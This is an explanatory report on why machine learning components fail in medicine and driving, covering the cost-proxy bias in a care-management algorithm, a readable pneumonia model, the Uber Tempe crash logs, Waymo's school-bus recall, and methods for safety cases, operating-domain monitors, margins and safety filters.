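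A smaller share of a model's alarms can be correct at a hospital where the disease is rarer, even if the model recognises the disease equally well. In Oregon, Epic's model caught 60% of sepsis cases and gave no alarm in 88% of visits without sepsis, and 26% of its alarms were correct. Sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so with the same two rates, only about 8% of alarms there would be correct.

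Performance can also drop because hospitals label X-rays differently. Mount Sinai's high rate of pneumonia came partly from very sick patients, many of them too unstable to go to the radiology department. But its labelling software also counted cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network that learned this looser standard would disagree with stricter labels elsewhere even if it looked only at the lungs. Chance in training can add to the difference. The eye networks that D'Amour and colleagues retrained, for example, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

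Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that their COVID-19 images from publications showed more visible disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. They relabelled the Spanish images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of different pneumonia rates by choosing which patients to include, but their patient records were not detailed enough to isolate every other difference between the hospitals.

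## Case reports: failures traced to how the problem was modelled

Hospital auditors usually have to infer from a model's outputs why it fails. In a few cases, researchers or accident investigators could also examine the training label, the model's terms, or a log of the software's decisions, which let them trace a failure to a particular choice, such as what to predict or which possibilities the software could represent.

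### Predicting cost instead of illness

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so they use software to select patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm, which Zhang and Coston cite as an example of a poor proxy. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, and could link them to the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

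The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

A score R is equally well calibrated for Black and White patients if those with the same score have the same average outcome Y:

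E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

This was roughly true when Y was cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But it was false when Y was illness, since at the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

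The two results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost understates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons for the lower cost, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. The failure came from using cost as the label, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed it.

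To test this, the researchers trained new predictors on the hospital's data in the same way but with different labels. They then looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs from the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group but made the predictor worse at finding expensive patients. The more widely quoted rise in that share, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from simulating a world without the gap in health, not from retraining. The researchers took the original algorithm's top 3% and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. HealthExec reports that retraining on a combination of health and cost reduced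 the bias by 84%.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from each level of the score would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have given 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is still a stand-in for what the health systems want to know, which is which patients would benefit most from extra help. They assume that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The count also depends on diagnoses, so it may miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

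### A pneumonia model that doctors could read

In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, the recorded deaths reflected the care patients had received, so they were an unreliable guide to the treatment decision they were meant to inform. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the neural network was never used on patients. The project chose logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, although its AUC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with the network's 0.86. The team inferred that the network, like the rule learner, had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. They knew several ways to correct that error, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data, but they could not tell what else the network had learned. It might have rated pregnant women as low risk if they, too, had received especially aggressive care. Logistic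 regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see the weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients from the project with a more flexible model family that people can still read. If p is the predicted probability of death, the model is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Each f_j is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each f_jk covers a pair of features, so a doctor can look at every term as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is much harder to read.

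The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph showed that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, apparently because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

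An expert can repair such a model by deleting a term or redrawing its graph. If a patient's other features imply a 10% risk of death, an asthma term of −0.5 lowers the model's estimate to about 6%. Deleting the term restores the 10%, and changing it to +0.5 gives about 15%. Asthmatics usually received intensive care, so the records can't show which figure is right, and the expert has to decide.

The repaired model would not score better on a same-distribution test either. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the model gets high test accuracy by predicting these patterns. He considers the unrepaired model good for use by health insurers, who can reasonably want to know what will happen under the usual care.

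A readable model also helps only if someone can read all of it. The pneumonia model had 56 terms. A second model in the same paper, for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues examined only the most important terms for three patients.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions from its logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

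The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was generally to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

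| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
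| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had therefore picked her up in good time. Someone crossing a road at 5 feet per second moves 2.5 feet in half a second, so two positions are enough to show her direction. But each time the label changed, the software had only one position to work from. When a label lasted longer, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software still predicted a path along the road instead of across it because of the goal attached to that label.

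The software could not assign any road user, even a pedestrian, the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian, and it never labelled this woman as one. Unlike the image classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of classes, it could label an object "none of these", but it then assumed the object would stay where it was.

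The fault was in the structure of the path prediction, which is a form of misspecification. More training data might have made the labels steadier, but it would not have added the missing goal or changed the rule about earlier positions. The logs are less informative about why the software never recognised a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk in one passage and to the general difficulty of identifying objects in another.

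Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers on the road. Jaywalking was part of the intended problem, and Uber had prepared its operators for it better than it had prepared its software.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent a collision. Braking could no longer prevent one, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

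The NTSB did not name the path prediction as the probable cause. It named the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show, and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little to keep them attentive. The NTSB attributed all of this to an inadequate safety culture.
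- The pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, and drugs had probably impaired her judgement.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

Other safeguards were missing too. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn. It had also designed its system to switch off Volvo's emergency braking while the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

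After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. It also removed the delay before emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation, a version from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, but Uber tested the changes together, so the result does not show how much each one mattered.

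### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. In December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo issued a recall because its cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus and then driven on too early. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

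Waymo's software included features to stop its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. According to Waymo, the features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

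The failure came from combining a new prediction method with an older driving rule in Waymo's software. The car should wait for a school bus and avoid blocking it, but the software could let the rule against blocking override the rule to wait. Waymo's update gave priority to waiting. A test that scored only the new predictions might have missed the problem, because an error that hardly affects average accuracy can still trigger the wrong rule.

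The report contains much less detail than the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash. It does not give the predictions for any particular bus or specify whether the new method is a trained model. The explanation comes from Waymo itself. The company dates the first known incident to 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

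The incidents continued after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, said five happened after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

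At least one later incident would have looked much like the fault in the recall to someone on the street, but the immediate error was human. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The account does not explain why the software needed human input.

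### How often do such failures happen?

A case report can explain a failure in detail, but it usually gives no reliable estimate of how common the failure is. Austin officials counted at least 19 incidents in the first months of the school year, and Good Morning America reports that school bus cameras recorded them. A district without cameras could have had as many incidents without knowing about them. To turn the count into a rate, we would need to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. Even that rate would not measure a single software fault, since the January incident had a different immediate cause.

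Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, so human drivers make this mistake too, but one incident is not enough to tell whether they make it more or less often.

In Tempe, Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. That figure doesn't show how often the path prediction failed, because most of those trips may not have involved anyone crossing away from a crosswalk. The software may also have made the same mistake on other trips without causing harm, and accident investigators are unlikely to see those cases because they start from a crash.

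Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias at one hospital because they had scores and health records for patients throughout the range of risk. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The extent of the bias in other products is less clear. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost, which suggests that cost was a common label. The size of the bias in each product would depend on its data and on how the health system used the scores.

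## Safety assurance: what can be claimed for a learned component

Before putting a learned component into a car or an aircraft, a manufacturer has to argue that dangerous failures will be rare enough. It can do this with a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

Engineers start by listing the hazards and estimating how likely and how harmful each is. They then design safeguards, set requirements for each part of the system, and collect evidence that the parts meet them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard that requires developers of autonomous products to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning.

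### Why test accuracy is not enough

George Pappas, who chaired the committee behind the National Academies report, says machine learning researchers may be happy with an accuracy of 95% or 97%, while engineers of safety-critical systems would like error rates of about one in a billion (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). An accuracy of 97% means an error rate of 3%, which is 30 million times the rate those engineers would like.

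Accuracy is usually measured in errors per image, while a safety target is usually stated in dangerous failures of the whole system per hour or per journey. A car's camera takes many images of the same pedestrian, so missing her in one image may do no harm, but missing her in every image could kill her. An accuracy score does not distinguish isolated misses from repeated misses of the same person.

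Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, so a high average can hide failures in uncommon conditions, as it did with the rare groups in Waterbirds. The National Academies therefore recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk, and setting stricter accuracy targets where errors would do more harm.

The training examples also have to serve as the component's specification, and they cannot cover every combination of inputs. Any claim about other inputs depends on the assumption that the component behaves smoothly between examples.

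### How much failure-free testing would be enough?

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

exp(−λn)

If a component has a constant failure rate of 3/n per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is about 5%. After n hours without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n per hour.

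To support a target of one failure in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take 342 years. If the fleet had a single failure, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the manufacturer retrains the component.

The bound holds only if future conditions match those of the test. Suppose a car drives for 3,000 hours without a failure, and three of those hours are foggy. The test bounds the car's overall failure rate at one per 1,000 hours, but its failure rate in fog only at one per hour. In a town with fog 10% of the time, the same evidence is consistent with a failure every 10 hours.

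Engineers have reached very low failure rates by combining testing with redundancy, known physics and careful development. For example, the National Academies put the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. A safety case for a learned component needs similar support alongside testing.

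### From a hazard to an error rate

An assurance argument has to connect a model's weaknesses to the harm they could cause. In his causal model for machine learning, the safety researcher Simon Burton calls weaknesses such as poor recognition of faded signs *insufficiencies*. Certain inputs trigger an insufficiency and produce an error, which becomes a hazard if the rest of the system does not catch it. Developers can reduce the risk at each step by collecting images of faded signs, keeping the system away from places that have them, or adding another way to detect the danger.

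Pai (2025) works out the numbers for one such argument in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area marked with a "No Entry" sign. A neural network detects the sign in images from an onboard camera. The pilots are also watching for signs, so the safety assessment rates a faulty alert as a minor failure, which US aviation guidance allows at a rate of up to one per 1,000 flight hours. Dividing this allowance among the parts of the system gives a requirement that the detector miss a sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

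At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 66 metres while the pilot reacts and the brakes bring it to a stop. The network has to find the sign from 85 metres away, which leaves a little over a second, or 12 images. The system raises the alert if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

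Σ_{i=7}^{12} (12 choose i) p^i (1 − p)^(12−i)

The probability of failure equals the allowance of 0.0002 when p, the probability of missing an image, is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, where the probability of failure is 0.00005. A network that misses one image in ten could therefore be good enough.

But the 12 images show the same sign within about a second, so the errors are not independent. If the sign is faded in one image, it is faded in all of them. Suppose the network misses every image of 1% of signs and about 9% of the images of the other signs. It still misses 10% of images overall, but the system fails on at least 1% of signs, 50 times the allowance.

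Pai acknowledges that real images violate the independence assumption. He argues that engineers can still use the assumption to set the requirements, as long as they test the finished component on realistic sequences. By the 3/n rule, a direct test of the allowance would need about 15,000 approaches to signs without a missed alert. Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 images to estimate the miss rate per image closely enough. These images have to be independent, so 12 images from one approach count as fewer than 12.

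His example also leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs. Pai says that the requirements are too optimistic as a result.

### Staying inside the operating domain

Developers can limit the harm from a wrong model by restricting its use to conditions they have tested. For example, a car might drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Pappas describes this as the usual approach in safety engineering, whereas machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

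The domain in which a learned component performs well can be narrower than it seems. The National Academies describe racing drones that learned to fly by reinforcement learning and beat a human champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed the drones.

The car also needs a monitor that detects when it has left its domain. Satellite positioning can show whether it is on a motorway, but detecting fog may require a learned vision system, which also makes mistakes. Suppose the car is outside its domain 1% of the time and the monitor detects this 95% of the time. The car then spends 0.05% of its time outside its domain undetected. If it has a dangerous failure every 100 hours in those conditions, this adds 5 failures per million hours of driving, which is 5,000 times a target of one failure per billion hours.

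Unfamiliar things also turn up inside the domain, such as a new type of vehicle on a motorway. A *novelty detector* is meant to flag them by comparing the network's internal description of an input with those of familiar inputs. However, networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task. A network trained only to distinguish cars from lorries may learn nothing about legs, so its description of a horse could closely resemble that of a car.

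Developers can test a novelty detector on objects they left out of training. According to the National Academies, the result is valid only if those objects are representative of the novelties the system will meet later, and nobody can check this before deployment. The Academies recommend that developers keep collecting examples of new objects after deployment, then retrain and retest the system.

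### Adding margins

A system can also allow for errors in its model by acting more cautiously than the model requires. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, for example, it can slow down and take more images. This works only if the car's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate. Developers have to calibrate these estimates using data that resemble the conditions of use.

*Trust-Calibrated Certified Repair for Physics-Constrained Decisions under Localized Model Misspecification* (Wang, 2026) compares uniform and targeted margins in simulated power grids. In these simulations, software adjusts a planned schedule until it satisfies every limit in the operator's model of the grid. If the model is wrong, the software can approve a schedule that overloads a real line. In one simulation based on real weather records, heat reduced the safe capacity of exposed lines to as little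 as 50% to 60% of the assumed value.

| How the software set the limits | Schedules within the true limits | Cost compared with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the operator's model | 89% | −0.6% |
| Reduced every limit by 15% | 77% | +1.4% |
| Used the best uniform reduction | 91% | +5.1% |
| Corrected the model and added targeted margins | 98% | −1.7% |

The 15% reduction made the results worse, perhaps because it left some cases with no acceptable schedule. Wang used the test results to choose the best uniform reduction, so an operator could not expect to do as well. The targeted method looks for lines where past measurements contradict the model, re-estimates their capacity, and adds a margin that depends on the remaining uncertainty.

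Wang proves that a schedule respects the true limits with a given probability, under the strong assumption that the margins cover the remaining model error with that probability. Lines with no detected error get almost no margin, so an error that past measurements did not reveal can still cause an overload.

The results also need independent confirmation, since they come from a single-author preprint that still has a placeholder for its first figure. The negative cost for the targeted method is odd, because no safe schedule should be cheaper than the best one chosen with perfect knowledge. The unsafe schedules or the way Wang averaged the costs may explain it.

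### Putting a check around the learned component

A *safety filter* checks each action that a controller proposes and replaces it if it could lead to danger. A simple filter for a car could compare the distance to an obstacle with the car's stopping distance. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 26 metres to stop. Engineers can verify this calculation completely, but the filter also needs the correct distance to the obstacle. If the filter and the controller both rely on the same camera network, neither will detect a pedestrian whom the network misses.

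Many filters also need a model of how the system moves. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) use a model that gives a set of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single prediction. The system may take an action only if every outcome in the set is safe and leaves it with another safe action.

Suppose a cart must stop before a ledge at 10 metres, and the command "advance" moves it between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, so it can safely use the command up to 8.5 metres. It tries the command there and moves 1.1 metres. If the engineers know that this distance changes by at most 0.1 metres for each metre along the floor, they can extend the safe range to about 8.86 metres. Yang and colleagues repeat these two steps, exploring the safe zone and using the new data to enlarge it, until neither the zone nor the model can improve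 further.

The guarantee holds only if the true outcome always lies in the model's set and outcomes change no faster than the engineers assume. The second condition is a Lipschitz constraint on the real world rather than on the model. Ice can break it. If the ice starts at 8.7 metres and the cart slides 2 metres, the cart goes over the ledge. In experiments on classic control tasks, the method expanded the safe zone without a violation.

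Engineers may be unable to write down a reliable set of outcomes for a robot that works from camera images. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies filters that use a learned *world model*, which predicts how the robot's internal description of the scene will change after each action. If the world model is wrong, a filter trained on its predictions can be wrong too.

The method measures the gap between each prediction and the description inferred from the next image. It uses recent gaps to set a radius around the next prediction, then evaluates the proposed action by the least safe state within that radius. The filter rarely interferes when predictions are accurate, and becomes more cautious as the gaps grow.

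In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the growing error and steered the car away from an obstacle. Another method looked for disagreement between the predictions of several models, but the models all made the same wrong prediction and the car crashed.

They also tested the filter on recorded runs of a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best rival method.

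The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. With the settings for the real robot, it states that in at least 75% of runs, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most

45% + 17/T

of the steps, where T is the number of steps and 17/T is a fraction. For a 10-second run of 150 steps, this is about 56%. The guarantee covers prediction errors, and says nothing directly about how often the robot drops the tomato. It also assumes that new runs resemble the runs used to set the maximum radius, although the filter's own interventions can make them different. Cao and Bansal say that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

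### Are simpler models safer?

The case for simpler or more constrained models is that people can understand and check them, as with the monotone risk score and the readable pneumonia model.

Large networks are much harder to verify than small ones. According to the National Academies, the leading methods for proving properties of neural networks work on small image datasets, but fall orders of magnitude short of the scale of the models that developers use for perception. The Academies consider it infeasible to scale these methods up to give meaningful guarantees for large language models. Even a successful proof usually covers only small changes to an image's pixels, not changes such as rain or a new type of vehicle.

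The loss of accuracy varies. The readable pneumonia model was not measurably less accurate than a random forest, but the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained to ignore texture lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The National Academies warn that a single model designed to withstand many changes in conditions may be so conservative that it performs poorly. Yang and colleagues similarly criticise hand-designed filters for often confining a system to an unnecessarily small safe zone.

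A large model with an outside check could be safer than a simple model that makes more mistakes. Similarly, a pressure tank with thicker walls is less likely to burst, but the explosion can be worse if it does, because the pressure is higher. A relief valve can make even a tank with thinner walls safer. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the separate braking system that Uber had switched off usually avoided the collision.

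The benefit of a separate check depends on how often it fails at the same time as the model. Suppose a learned driver makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and a separate brake fails to catch one mistake in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous mistake gets through once in a million hours. If 1% of the driver's mistakes happen in fog that also keeps the brake from detecting them, one gets through about every 91,000 hours, or 11 times as often.

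A fair comparison would also give the simple model an outside check, but none of the evidence here compares both designs on the same task with equally good checks. Where a readable model predicts about as well, as with the pneumonia records, it seems the better choice because experts can correct it. For recognising pedestrians in images, a small, easily verified model may make too many mistakes, so a larger model with an independent check is more promising. The safety case then depends heavily on the check and on evidence that it does not fail on the same inputs as the model.

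### What standards and regulators ask for

Existing documents on AI safety cover data, operating domains and, to some extent, the choice of model, but much of this is guidance. According to Frueh, Jonathan How of MIT, another member of the National Academies committee, said in 2025 that such guidance had progressed but was still inadequate.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, provides information on AI and functional safety across industries but does not set requirements. It covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and the use of AI to design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A developer therefore has a reason to choose a simpler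 model for a safety function or to put a conventional safeguard around a complex one.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, the quality and completeness of its data, design measures that limit the effects of failures, and the evidence for an assurance argument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in March 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Under this guidance, applicants should define the operating domain and show that their data are complete and representative of it. When they choose a model family, they should weigh the risk that it is too limited against the risk that it is too sensitive to the training sample. They should also show that training is reproducible. Stress tests on retrained models could add to this evidence.

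Pai points out that the EASA guidance does not explain how to turn a safety target into requirements for a model, or which measures and values to use. Aviation guidelines for conventional software offer little help, because they are designed to rely on a rigorous development process rather than failure probabilities. When Pai wrote in 2025, industry committees were still drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft. An applicant using his method would therefore have to justify each step from the safety target to the miss rate, including the assumption that errors on successive images are independent.
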